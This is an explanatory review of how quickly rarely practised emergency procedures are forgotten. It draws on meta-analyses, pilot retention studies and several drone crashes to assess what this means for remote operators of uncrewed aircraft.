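# How fast rarely practised emergency procedures are forgotten, and what this means for remote operators of uncrewed aircraft

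## What a retention curve measures, and why it matters for remote operators

Skill decay is the decline in a person's performance over a period when they do not use what they learned. Psychologists have measured it since the early twentieth century, at first in typing and juggling and later in the work of soldiers, pilots and doctors. It matters most in jobs that train people for rare events, such as that of the remote operator, who supervises or controls one or more uncrewed aircraft from a ground station. On an ordinary shift, the aircraft follows its programmed route while the operator watches. Occasionally there is a contingency, an abnormal event that calls for a set response, such as a lost control link, a navigation failure or a need to divert.

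An operator might finish training in January after practising the lost-link procedure in the simulator until she can complete every step without help. The procedure requires her to recognise that the aircraft no longer receives her commands, work out which route it will now fly by itself, tell air traffic control, and make sure that no stale command reaches the aircraft when the link returns. If the link first drops ten months later, as the aircraft is coming in to land, her actions in the next minute will depend partly on how much of the training she retains, which retention studies try to measure.

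Carrying out one emergency step too late can contribute to the loss of an aircraft. On August 6, 2021, a US Air Force RQ-4B, a large reconnaissance aircraft, had been flying for nearly 14 hours when the operators' workstations locked up and the aircraft turned for home on a preprogrammed route. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the pilot on the ground could have let it land by itself by promptly cutting the control link, but cut the link too late, and the aircraft began a missed approach. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022), a second pilot and an instructor then took over and commanded an altitude when they should have commanded a new route. The aircraft arrived about 4,000 feet too high, overshot the base and crashed in a field. Neither account gives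 the date any of the three last practised the procedure, so forgetting is only one possible explanation.

### How a retention study works

To measure forgetting, an experimenter trains people to a set standard, tests them, and tests them again after a delay. The retention interval is the time between the end of training (or the last practice) and the next test or use. A retention curve plots performance against the retention interval.

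The design is more than a century old. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes how an experimenter named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another early typist returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, by then over 80 years old. These early subjects usually could not match their old level at first, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it.

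They also tested the same people repeatedly, which distorts a retention curve because each test gives some practice. Swift tested his two jugglers every month for five months before he looked at longer gaps. Tatel describes a cleaner design, which few researchers use. One group returns only after the short interval, another only after the long one, and a third after both, so the experimenter can see how much the early test helped.

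Without a test at the end of training, nobody can tell whether a person forgot a procedure or never learned it. In April 2006 a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze. The checklist required him to match the levers on a second console to those on the frozen one before moving control to it. He didn't, and a lever in its middle position shut off the fuel. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that he was not proficient in emergency procedures. But neither his syllabus nor his training record specified which emergency procedures he had practised, so he may have forgotten the step or never drilled it.

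What people do during the interval also matters. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011), in *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, distinguish pure decay, the change over an interval with no practice or exposure, from residual decay, the change that remains after whatever practice the job provided. They studied F-16 pilots who continued their normal duties for three or six months, so they could measure only residual decay. They suggest that the closest a working air force could come to pure decay would be pilots grounded at a remote site with no simulator or training materials.

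A remote operator probably falls somewhere between regular practice and pure non-use. Ordinary shifts keep her map reading and radio calls fresh but do little to maintain her skill at cutting the link at the right moment. For that skill, the retention interval may be close to pure non-use even if she works every day.

### Putting a number on the loss

Suppose five operators take a test on a 20-step lost-link procedure, with one point for each correct step. The scores are invented.

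| Operator | Before training | End of training | First attempt six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| C | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| E | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Average | 8 | 18 | 15 |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 2 at the end of training and 2 again at the retest. The standardized mean difference, d, is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation:

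d = (15 − 18) / 2 = −1.5

So the average fell by one and a half standard deviations. Researchers like d because it lets them put seconds, errors and checklist steps on a common scale. (These five are forgetting fast: Tatel's pooled estimate for accuracy is a loss of about 0.08 per month.)

Retention can also be measured against the training gain, which is the improvement in score from the start of training to the end. Here the gain is 18 − 8 = 10 points. The operators still have 15 − 8 = 7 of those points, so they have retained 70% of the gain and lost 30%.

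A d of −1.5 and a retention figure of 70% describe the same five people, although the first looks much worse. The d is large because the operators' scores were close together after training. If their scores had been spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 4, the same three-point loss would have given a d of −0.75. Neither figure shows whether anyone is fit to handle a lost link. With a pass mark of 16, all five passed at the end of training, but only B and E pass six months later. The average also doesn't show which steps were forgotten, and some steps matter far more than others in this job. For the RQ-4B, a single late action turned a recoverable lockup into a missed approach.

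The starting point of the curve also matters. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill retention from the research organisation MITRE, cites a 1972 review in which Gardlin and Sitterley identified performance in the final training period as the main predictor of retention at any given interval. A curve from people who barely reached the standard is therefore a poor guide to people who kept training well past it.

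### Motor skill, cognitive skill and factual knowledge

Motor skill is the ability to move a control accurately, such as when holding an aircraft on its glide path by hand. Cognitive skill covers remembering the steps of a procedure, diagnosing a fault, keeping track of the aircraft's position and choosing what to do. Factual knowledge, which psychologists call declarative knowledge, is knowing that something is true, for example that the aircraft will go back to the throttle setting on the console once the link returns.

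People can know how a task is done and still fail to do it. Tatel gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised every step of a difficult recipe but cannot cook it under time pressure. He therefore excludes tests answered aloud or by multiple choice from his analysis. For the same reason, passing a written quiz on an emergency procedure is weak evidence that an operator could carry it out.

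Authors use the word "procedural" in two ways. Tatel applies it to any learned action with a non-verbal motor component, including juggling. In much of the aviation literature, it means following a sequence of steps. Gawron cites a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge that uses the second sense and tested people on controlling a space vehicle from launch to orbit and on its emergency procedures. Continuous control degraded only moderately until three months had passed without practice, while procedural performance degraded strongly after one month. Confusing the two meanings could therefore mislead a reader about which skills last.

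Most of what a remote operator does in a contingency looks like the step-following that Sitterley and Berge found to be easily forgotten. Cutting a link takes almost no dexterity, but it is hard to remember to do it and to act before it is too late.

### Why the first attempt matters

Recovering a decayed skill is called relearning, and it is usually quick, which helps anyone planning a refresher course. Gardlin and Sitterley found that people typically regained their final training level in less than half the trials the original training took. In the space-vehicle study, one warm-up improved performance and five brought people back to proficiency.

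It also makes some retention results look better than they should. Suppose the five invented operators repeat the test four times on the day they return, and their average scores are 15, 17, 18 and 18. The first attempt gives the earlier d of −1.5. A researcher who averages all four attempts gets a score of 17, which gives a d of −0.5 (with the same standard deviation of 2) and a loss of only 10% of the training gain. That average mixes what the operators retained with what they relearned during the test, and an operator who loses the link in a real flight gets only the first attempt.

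Holt and colleagues designed their study to measure skill decay and recovery separately. Their pilots came back for two days. The researchers measured decay by comparing performance on the first day with performance at the end of training, and measured how far the skill had recovered by making the same comparison for the second day.

People can relearn a skill even within a single trial. In a tracking task, where a person keeps a pointer on a moving target, each trial involves many small corrections, and each correction is a chance to relearn. Tatel suggests that this may partly explain the long-standing finding that people retain continuous tasks better than tasks with a fixed sequence and a clear end. Each step of a lost-link checklist comes up only once, so the operator has no chance to relearn it along the way.

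### Automation and the missing practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervisors get so little practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, argued that automation removes the practice on which taking over depends. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely need a person. The argument explains why skills decline but gives no rate of decay, and a skill that lasts three years without practice needs a very different training schedule from one that lasts three months.

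Bainbridge treated lost skill separately from two other reasons a supervisor may fail, both of which can affect even an operator who has just finished training. The first is that the supervisor may not notice the problem. Drawing on earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. The second is that the supervisor may not know the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no such time.

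The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an MQ-9A that crashed at Kanoya Air Base, Japan, in August 2023 describes a crew that failed to notice a problem. Three seconds after touchdown, the aircraft lost the signal from the ground station. It went to full power by itself and took off again, while the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle. Standard practice was to push the lever forward to match, or to disconnect the ground station. The crew did neither, so when the signal returned six seconds after lift-off, the engine dropped back to the lever's idle setting and the aircraft stalled. It hit the runway 30 seconds after the link first failed.

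A long retention interval can hardly explain this. The pilot was qualified as an instructor and had flown 48 sorties in the previous 90 days. Link faults had occurred daily during the deployment, and the crew's standard preflight briefing covered lost-link emergencies. The board found that the crew had overlooked a loud beep, a red warning and a change of camera picture. They could tell the aircraft was going around but did not realise it had entered its lost-link program.

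The second crew in the RQ-4B accident did not know that the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high. They also did not know how its missed-approach logic worked, which is a different kind of gap because it concerns the system in general. They could have forgotten the logic, or their original training may not have covered it.

A typical retention test removes both problems, because the participant knows that a test has begun and the experimenter usually sets up the situation. Scores from such tests therefore probably overstate how well an operator would do in a real contingency, unless the experimenter has also withheld a checklist that the operator would have at her console. The Predator B pilot had a checklist at his console but did not consult it.

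## What pooled analyses of hundreds of studies show

A single retention study usually covers one task, a few dozen people and one or two retention intervals. A meta-analysis pools many such studies. The analyst converts every result to a standardized mean difference (d), gives more weight to the more informative studies, and looks for a pattern across the whole set. Three relevant meta-analyses of skill decay all found that skills decline without use, but their estimates of how quickly differ a good deal, and much of the difference seems to come from the kinds of task they pooled.

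The oldest of these pooled analyses, published by Winfred Arthur and three colleagues in 1998, is a major source of the idea that unused skills decay steeply. They collected 189 data points from 53 articles. In their abstract, they report a d of −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year of non-use. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would move an average trainee to about the 8th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training. They also found more loss on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and more when researchers scored accuracy (−1.02) than when they scored speed (−0.33).

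Between the ends of that range, the results are much messier. Tatel reprints the 1998 table and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only tasks with a motor component. The two right-hand columns show his results for accuracy scores.

| Retention interval | 1998 data points | 1998 d | Motor tasks only: data points | Motor tasks only: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | +0.02 | none | none |
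| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 91 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 9 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 14 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 67 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 2 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 6 | −1.12 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 7 | −2.51 |

The 1998 values don't fall steadily. The loss is largest in the second week and, leaving aside the first day, smallest between one and three months. This is probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks, not because people do better after two months than after ten days. In the row for one to seven days, individual results run from −5.24 to +0.82. About half of all the data points come from intervals of a week or less, and only three come from intervals longer than a year.

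The last row also doesn't match the abstract, which gives −1.4 rather than −1.27. The table contains 178 of the 189 data points, so the two figures may come from slightly different sets of studies. The row has only three results, so adding or dropping one could easily change the average that much. Three results are also weak evidence for what happens after a year.

The loss in the first week is −1.01 in the 1998 analysis but only −0.13 in Tatel's, which kept only motor tasks. Each analysis has about 90 data points for that week. Tatel thinks the difference is largely because the 1998 analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget within days. His search also found more studies, so the tasks are not the only difference. Beyond a year, his analysis shows a much larger loss than the 1998 one, although his figure comes from only seven data points. Motor skills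 therefore show little of the early loss, and their serious losses come after six months.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010; the same analysis appeared as a book chapter, Wang et al. 2013) covered only training relevant to workplaces. It pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts and found a smaller overall loss, −0.38. For intervals longer than a day, the averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the interval. But in a regression that accounted for the type of task, longer non-use went with more decay. The data stopped at 180 days, so they can't confirm or contradict the large losses that the other analyses found after a year.

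### Straight lines for accuracy, speed and mixed scores

It is hard to work out a rate of loss from rows as uneven as those in the 1998 table, so Tatel's main analysis treats the retention interval as a continuous number of months. He and his adviser, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, later published the analysis in a journal as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. The dissertation has 1,352 effect sizes from the same number of sources and gives the coefficients in more detail, but the monthly rates are the same in both.

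Tatel and a team of assistants screened more than 20,000 records. They kept a study only if it tested adults on a hands-on task at least twice, at least 24 hours apart, with little or no use of the skill in between. When a report gave results for each trial, Tatel used only the first trial after the interval, so that relearning would not affect the score. Many reports gave only an average over several trials, so the data still reflect some relearning.

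He then fitted a meta-regression, which finds the straight line that best relates effect size to retention interval. He fitted separate lines for accuracy scores (errors, percentage correct, distance from a target), speed scores (completion time, reaction time) and scores that mix the two, because people can trade speed for accuracy. A trainee who returns after a year and works slowly and carefully may be as accurate as before but take twice as long, and her accuracy score alone would show no loss.

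| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 829 | 267 | 180 |
| Intercept (95% confidence interval) | −0.25 (−0.31 to −0.19) | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.03) | −0.58 (−0.73 to −0.44) |
| Change in d per month (95% confidence interval) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.02) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.04) |

From these coefficients Tatel calculated the d to expect after each further three months:

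| Months since training | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.95 | −1.18 | −1.42 | −1.65 | −1.88 | −2.12 |
| Speed | −0.33 | −0.52 | −0.71 | −0.90 | −1.09 | −1.28 | −1.47 | −1.66 |
| Mixed | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1.14 | −1.33 | −1.51 | −1.70 | −1.89 | −2.07 |

On these lines, accuracy takes 9 to 12 months to fall by one standard deviation. An average trainee would then be at about the 16th percentile of the end-of-training group, and someone who had finished at the 90th percentile would be at about the 61st. The same loss takes 12 to 15 months for speed and 6 to 9 months for mixed scores.

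The intercept is the loss that the line implies at an interval of zero, before anyone has had time to forget. It probably reflects a quick drop in the first days or weeks that a straight line can't fit. For mixed scores, it equals more than nine months of decline at the mixed rate. Most of the mixed scores (150 of 180) come from medical and dental tasks, so the mixed-score line mainly describes clinical procedures.

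Tatel also ran a smaller check on 71 effect sizes for which he had only test statistics or a d reported in the original study. The monthly slopes for accuracy and mixed scores were about the same as in the main analysis, but all three intercepts were close to zero. He suspects that many of these figures are averages over several trials after the interval, so relearning hid the initial drop. If he is right, the larger intercepts in the main analysis are the better guide to a first attempt.

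### How long until half the training gain is gone

To set these losses against what people had learned, Tatel pooled the training gains too. They were 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.89 for speed and 2.47 for mixed scores. The half-loss time is the point at which the predicted loss reaches half of that gain:

months to half loss = (half the training gain − the loss at the intercept) / monthly loss

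With the slopes taken to three decimal places from the predicted values, this gives:

- Accuracy: (0.745 − 0.25) / 0.078 = 6.3 months
- Speed: (0.945 − 0.14) / 0.063 = 12.8 months
- Mixed: (1.235 − 0.58) / 0.062 = 10.6 months

The published paper gives about 6.5, 13 and 11 months, so the arithmetic reproduces its figures closely.

The monthly slopes for speed and accuracy are too close for the data to tell them apart, so these figures don't establish that speed lasts twice as long. Much of the gap between the half-loss times comes from the other two numbers in the formula. If speed scores had the same training gain as accuracy scores, their half-loss time would drop from about 13 months to under 10. The training gains also come from fewer studies than the lines do (560 effect sizes for accuracy, against 829), and the two calculations use different standard deviations. "Half the gain" is therefore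 a rough conversion, less exact than a percentage calculated from the raw scores of a single group.

The uncertainty in the slopes matters more. If we put the ends of each slope's confidence interval into the formula and hold the other two numbers fixed, the half-loss time is 5 to 8 months for accuracy, 7 to 16 months for mixed scores, and 7 months to more than three years for speed. Only the accuracy figure is precise enough to be much use for scheduling, and only as an average over very different tasks.

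Tatel also estimates when the whole gain from training would be gone: just after 15 months for accuracy, 27 for speed and 30 for mixed scores. The longest interval in the regressions is 24 months, so the figures for speed and mixed scores are extrapolations. They also assume the decline stays linear. A straight line would eventually put trained people below their level before training, which makes no sense, so the real decline has to flatten at some point.

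### How far to trust the lines

The retention interval explains only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy, 5% for speed and 15% for mixed scores. Most of the remaining variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Tatel puts this share, called I², at 83% for accuracy, 73% for speed and 86% for mixed scores. So the task, the training, the people or the test must matter a great deal.

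After allowing for the interval, the true accuracy results still vary between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.65 in the units of the table above. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them at six months would lie between −2.0 and +0.55, around the predicted −0.72. So if we know only that somebody has gone six months without practising a motor task, the result could be anything from a severe loss to a modest improvement. The average is fairly well established, but it's a poor forecast for any particular procedure.

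Long intervals are also scarce. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main dataset, 218 were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months and 14 longer than a year. Tatel left out two extreme cases, at 60 and 120 months, because they would have influenced the fitted lines too strongly. For speed, only about a quarter of the effect sizes come from intervals of more than a month. The predictions for 12 months and beyond therefore depend on a small number of studies, and the many studies with short intervals provide little evidence of whether those predictions are right.

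The shape of the decline is less certain than the dissertation suggests when it concludes that skills decline linearly with time. Tatel also tested curves, which fitted no better than a straight line for speed and mixed scores. For accuracy a curve did fit better, but it rose at some point, which would mean that people improve by waiting longer. He rejected it because it made no theoretical or practical sense. That is reasonable, but he therefore chose the straight line for accuracy partly because it was more plausible, and the data would also allow other shapes, such as a fast early drop that levels off.

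Another reason for caution is that the slope is based mostly on comparisons between different studies. A study with a one-week interval may test finger tapping in students, while one with a one-year interval may test resuscitation in nurses. Few of the comparisons follow one group through several months. The slope will be too steep if easily forgotten tasks happen to be more common at long intervals, and too shallow if they are less common there. Dropout could also distort the slope, because people who return for a second test may not be typical of those who trained. The main dataset represents about 58,000 people at the end of training and 30,000 at the retest, although one study with very heavy losses accounts for a large part of that gap.

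In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes, people scored higher after the retention interval than at the end of training. Most of these gains (256) came from intervals of a week or less, where the retest may simply have continued the learning. The other 122 are harder to explain. Relearning during the test or unrecorded practice could have raised the scores. Some participants may also have traded speed for accuracy, and in 16 of the 122 cases the same study reported a gain on one and a loss on the other. Tatel takes these gains as a sign that even the negative effect sizes may understate the real loss, since the same problems would make a decline look smaller without turning it into a gain.

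Publication bias can arise when journals prefer striking results, and here it could make forgetting look either worse or milder than it is, since some researchers want to show that forgetting is serious and others that their training lasts. Average losses in accuracy were larger in unpublished work (−0.53) than in published work (−0.35), though the confidence intervals overlap. The monthly slope, however, was 0.09 shallower in unpublished studies, and since the pooled slope is only 0.08, that leaves little or no monthly decline in them. Some of the largest losses also came from very small samples, and one of two statistical tests for bias in the accuracy data was significant. Tatel judges that the bias is unlikely to have changed the results much. That may be right for the average loss, but bias is harder to dismiss for the rate of decline, because the difference in slopes is as large as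 the pooled slope itself.

### Real-world tasks decline more slowly than laboratory tasks

Because so much variation remains, Tatel looked for features of the task or study that change the slope. The clearest difference is between laboratory tasks, such as tracking a target or pressing keys in sequence, and tasks from sport or a job. The coefficients in his appendices give a separate accuracy line for each:

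- Laboratory tasks: d = −0.13 − 0.16 × months
- Real-world tasks: d = −0.33 − 0.05 × months

Predicted performance on real-world tasks starts lower than on laboratory tasks but declines at about a third of the rate, so the two are equal shortly before two months. At six months the predicted loss is 1.09 standard deviations for laboratory tasks and 0.63 for real-world ones. If training produced the pooled gain of 1.49 on both kinds of task, people would lose half of it after about four months on laboratory tasks and about eight months on real-world ones. Eight months is therefore probably a better rough figure for a working procedure than the headline six and a half.

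Tatel suggests that skill declines more slowly on real-world tasks because people are more motivated to do well on tasks they see as real. Real tasks are also more complex on average, and he can't tell whether motivation or complexity explains the difference. People may also practise real-world tasks between the two tests. A medical student may come across the procedure on a ward, for example, whereas nobody uses a laboratory tracking apparatus in ordinary life. Tatel thinks it highly likely that some authors failed to report such exposure. If so, that practice explains part of the slower decline, and a person who never uses the skill would lose it faster.

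Splitting the real-world tasks further gives the following lines for accuracy:

| Task type | Effect sizes | Intercept | Change in d per month | Predicted d at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 275 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −1.08 |
| Medical and dental | 253 | −0.53 | −0.04 | −0.77 |
| Military and transportation | 66 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Sports | 208 | −0.24 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Miscellaneous | 27 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

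The military and transportation group includes flying, driving, gunnery, using a squad radio and escaping from a submerged helicopter. Its line is flat, but 66 effect sizes are too few to establish that these skills don't fade. The confidence interval for the difference between its slope and the laboratory slope runs from 0.07 to 0.24 per month. Even if the laboratory slope were exactly right, this group's slope could be anything from a loss of 0.09 per month, slightly worse than the pooled rate, to a gain of 0.08.

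Speed scores for the same group show the opposite pattern. They fall by 0.14 per month, faster than the 0.11 for laboratory tasks, though the estimate rests on only 22 effect sizes and the difference is not statistically significant. Returning soldiers and pilots may protect their accuracy by slowing down, which would be a problem for someone with only seconds to cut a control link. With so few results, the difference could equally be noise. Tatel concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say that any one type of real-world task decays faster than another.

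### Complex tasks, and tests that last long enough to relearn

The meta-analyses mostly found that people forget complicated tasks more slowly than simple ones, even though there is more to forget. In Wang's data, as Tatel reports them, the loss was 0.50 for tasks with few distinct steps and 0.26 for tasks with many. It was 0.61 for tasks whose conditions stayed the same and 0.20 for those whose conditions kept changing. Coordination was the exception, as tasks that required people to sequence their actions tightly and perform them quickly showed more loss (0.45) than tasks that didn't (0.29).

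Tatel rated tasks on the same three dimensions and also concluded that people retain complex tasks better over time. That holds for the slope, but his equations give a different answer for the first months. On mixed scores, a task with the lowest rating for number of steps has the line d = −0.09 − 0.15 × months. For a task with the highest rating it is d = −0.89 − 0.03 × months. The many-step task looks better only after about six or seven months. At three months the predicted loss is 0.98 for the many-step task and 0.54 for the simple one, and at a year it is 1.25 against 1.89. So "complex skills last longer" is misleading for anyone whose retention interval is a few months. (The accuracy scores show the same crossing, but at less than three months and with a smaller gap.)

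A similar crossing appears when Tatel compares continuous tasks with tasks that follow a fixed sequence to a clear end, such as checklists. On mixed scores, fixed-sequence tasks fell by 0.14 per month and continuous tasks by only 0.03, although the continuous tasks started much lower. On accuracy scores, both fell at almost the same rate. The pooled data therefore only partly support the old rule that people forget fixed sequences faster.

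It is also uncertain whether people retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, point out that most research on decay has used simple tasks, such as word lists. A complex task takes longer to test because all its parts have to be completed, and this gives people time to relearn the skill during the test. They cite an earlier experiment in which people lost almost none of their skill at a complex command-and-control simulation over eight weeks (d of about −0.11). The researchers who ran it attributed the small loss to the task's complexity.

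Their own experiment shows that a short warm-up can change such a result. They trained 81 students, in teams of three, for five hours on a simulated oil-rig rescue, and brought them back after an average of 73 days. Each mission lasted up to ten minutes and earned points for survivors rescued and oil valves shut. Some participants first played a mission alone, controlling everything themselves, and then one as a team. The others started with the team mission. Team performance had decayed most when the team mission came first, so one solo mission of up to ten minutes was enough to reduce the measured loss. A slow start can also go unnoticed in a score that covers ten minutes, though it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

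### Occasional practice

Tatel's analysis also suggests that occasional use protects a skill. He marked an effect size as involving practice if the authors mentioned some opportunity for it, such as access to a simulator, or if the same people had already taken an earlier retention test. Accuracy declined by 0.02 per month with such opportunities and by 0.08 without them. He concludes that organisations might benefit from occasionally testing their staff's retention.

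Tatel's intercepts complicate this. The line without practice starts at −0.21, while the line with practice starts at −0.80. At six months, the predicted loss is larger for people who had some practice (0.92) than for people who had none (0.69), and the lines don't cross until nearly ten months. The two groups of studies probably differ in other ways, since a little practice is unlikely to make people worse for most of a year. Many of Tatel's examples of unplanned practice involve medical students, and medical tasks start from a low intercept anyway. People taking a second retention test have also usually waited longer than people taking their first.

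Only 83 of the 829 accuracy results involved any opportunity to practise, and people with access to a simulator may not have used it. Opportunities to practise had no clear effect on speed scores. There are other reasons to think practice preserves skill, but comparing these studies with each other can't show how much a given amount of practice helps. Measuring that requires experiments in which researchers assign refresher practice to some people but not others.

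### What the lines leave out

Tatel excluded spoken and multiple-choice tests, as well as purely mental tasks that earlier meta-analyses had counted, such as visual search and detecting letters. The tasks he included range from juggling and golf to intubation and flying. A few are closer to what a remote operator does at a console, such as doing a menu-based computer task, using an army command post system, and diagnosing a fault in a tank turret. But these are a small part of the collection, and he gives no separate estimate for them. The rates of 0.08 and 0.06 per month are averages for hands-on performance and don't directly measure how quickly people lose the ability to work out what has gone wrong and choose what to do.

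The older meta-analyses suggest that this ability may fade faster. In Wang's data, tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones decayed most, and mostly physical tasks decayed least. Cognitive tasks also decayed more than physical ones in the 1998 analysis. A contingency that calls for a diagnosis and a few clicks looks more like the tasks that decayed most. How much faster the ability would fade is unclear, because the cognitive tasks in the 1998 analysis included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with diagnosing a lost link.

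## Follow-up tests of pilots after months of little or no practice

Pilots resemble remote operators more than most of the people in the pooled analyses do. They follow procedures, talk to air traffic control and train for emergencies that most of them rarely face. Four studies tested flying skill after gaps of three months to two years. Their results differed considerably, and much of the difference seems to depend on how much people flew in between.

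### Four months away from a simulator

Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer ran the classic experiment on forgetting how to fly, published as a technical report in 1960 and as a journal article in 1971. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) give the numbers from the 1960 version in *Degradation of Learned Skills*. The subjects were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois. After four hours of classes, they flew the same instrument mission in a ground-based trainer in daily 50-minute sessions. One group had five sessions and the other had ten, which gave the second group little more than eight hours at the controls. Both groups then went about 121 days without practice.

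The experimenters recorded how far each student strayed from the correct altitude, airspeed, bank and heading, and marked each procedural step right or wrong. They measured procedural loss as the increase in errors from the last training session to the first session back, as a percentage of all possible errors.

| Type of procedure | Loss after 5 sessions of training | Loss after 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|
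| Steps done without flying at the same time | 28.2% | 20.9% |
| Steps done while flying | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Emergency steps, done while flying and without warning | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| All procedures | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The students made about four more errors on the emergency steps than before, out of roughly 21 possible. Their control of the aircraft declined less. The ten-session group had become significantly worse only at holding airspeed, and the five-session group at holding airspeed, altitude and bank. Mengelkoch and his colleagues thought none of these losses was large enough to matter in flight. The students needed two to four sessions to fly as accurately as they had at the end of training.

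Doubling the training didn't clearly reduce the loss on emergency steps, since the difference between 20.0% and 16.7% was not statistically significant. But the ten-session group finished training at a higher level and was still ahead four months later, which may matter more to someone planning training than the rate of loss.

The emergency test is a good match for a remote operator's contingency, because the students had no warning and had to keep flying while they dealt with it. The students are less like professional operators, though, and someone who has drilled a procedure for weeks might lose much less than someone with eight hours in a trainer. The comparison between control and procedures also depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, because feet of altitude and missed steps have no common unit.

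### Private pilots over two years

*Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) followed 42 employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mostly engineers and technicians, who had earned private pilot certificates in an earlier project. A check pilot flew with them in a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft, 8, 16 and 24 months after certification. Each flight took about three hours and covered the same tasks as their original test. The check pilot recorded whether each measure was within a set tolerance, such as 5 knots either side of the correct airspeed.

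The pilots got about 91% of the measures right at certification, 62% after 16 months and 58% after 24, averaged over 27 tasks. These averages mix people with very different amounts of practice, because some of them received about 48 hours of instrument training (flying without outside references) through other FAA projects during the study.

When retested at eight months, the seven people who had received no further training had lost 26.6 percentage points, while those who had just finished most of their instrument training had lost only 5.8. This second group then largely stopped flying, apart from a short course on twin-engine aircraft, and lost another 21.5 points by the 16-month check. Its total loss was then about 27 points, much the same as the first group's at eight months. So the extra training seems to have only delayed the loss.

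Childs and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the untrained group's loss occurred in the first eight months, which would differ from Tatel's straight lines. The evidence is weak, because only four untrained people took both the 8-month and 16-month checks, and each check gave them three hours of practice, which could have stopped a further decline. Nobody tested the group before eight months, so most of the loss could have come in the first few weeks or built up steadily.

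The scores for individual tasks cover everyone who took each check, whatever training they had received:

| Task (percentage of measures correct) | Certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Forced landing | 95 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Recovery from an unusual attitude, on instruments | 97 | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| Go-around (abandoning a landing) | 100 | 90 | 85 | 78 |
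| Accelerated stall | 90 | 51 | 52 | 57 |
| Radio communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Landing at a field without a control tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |
| Engine run-up and pre-takeoff check | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

Perhaps surprisingly, the pilots kept their emergency skills better than most others. Over two years, the score fell by 15 points for an engine failure and 19 for a forced landing, against an average of about 33 for all tasks. (The apparent recovery between 16 and 24 months probably reflects dropout and the practice gained from earlier checks.)

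Those scores count every measure equally, although some steps matter far more than others. A pilot could score well on an engine failure and still miss the one action that might have restarted the engine. At 24 months, 52% of the pilots did not turn on the carburettor heat after the simulated engine failure. Carburettor heat melts ice in the carburettor, which may be what stopped the engine. In the forced landing, 26% chose a poor place to land and 26% could not state the correct procedure.

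Performance barely declined on the pre-takeoff check, the only task with a checklist. Every pilot remembered to use the checklist at certification and again at 16 months, and using it left little else to remember. This is encouraging for remote operators, who usually have checklists at their consoles, but they still have to think of using them, which the pilot of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales did not do.

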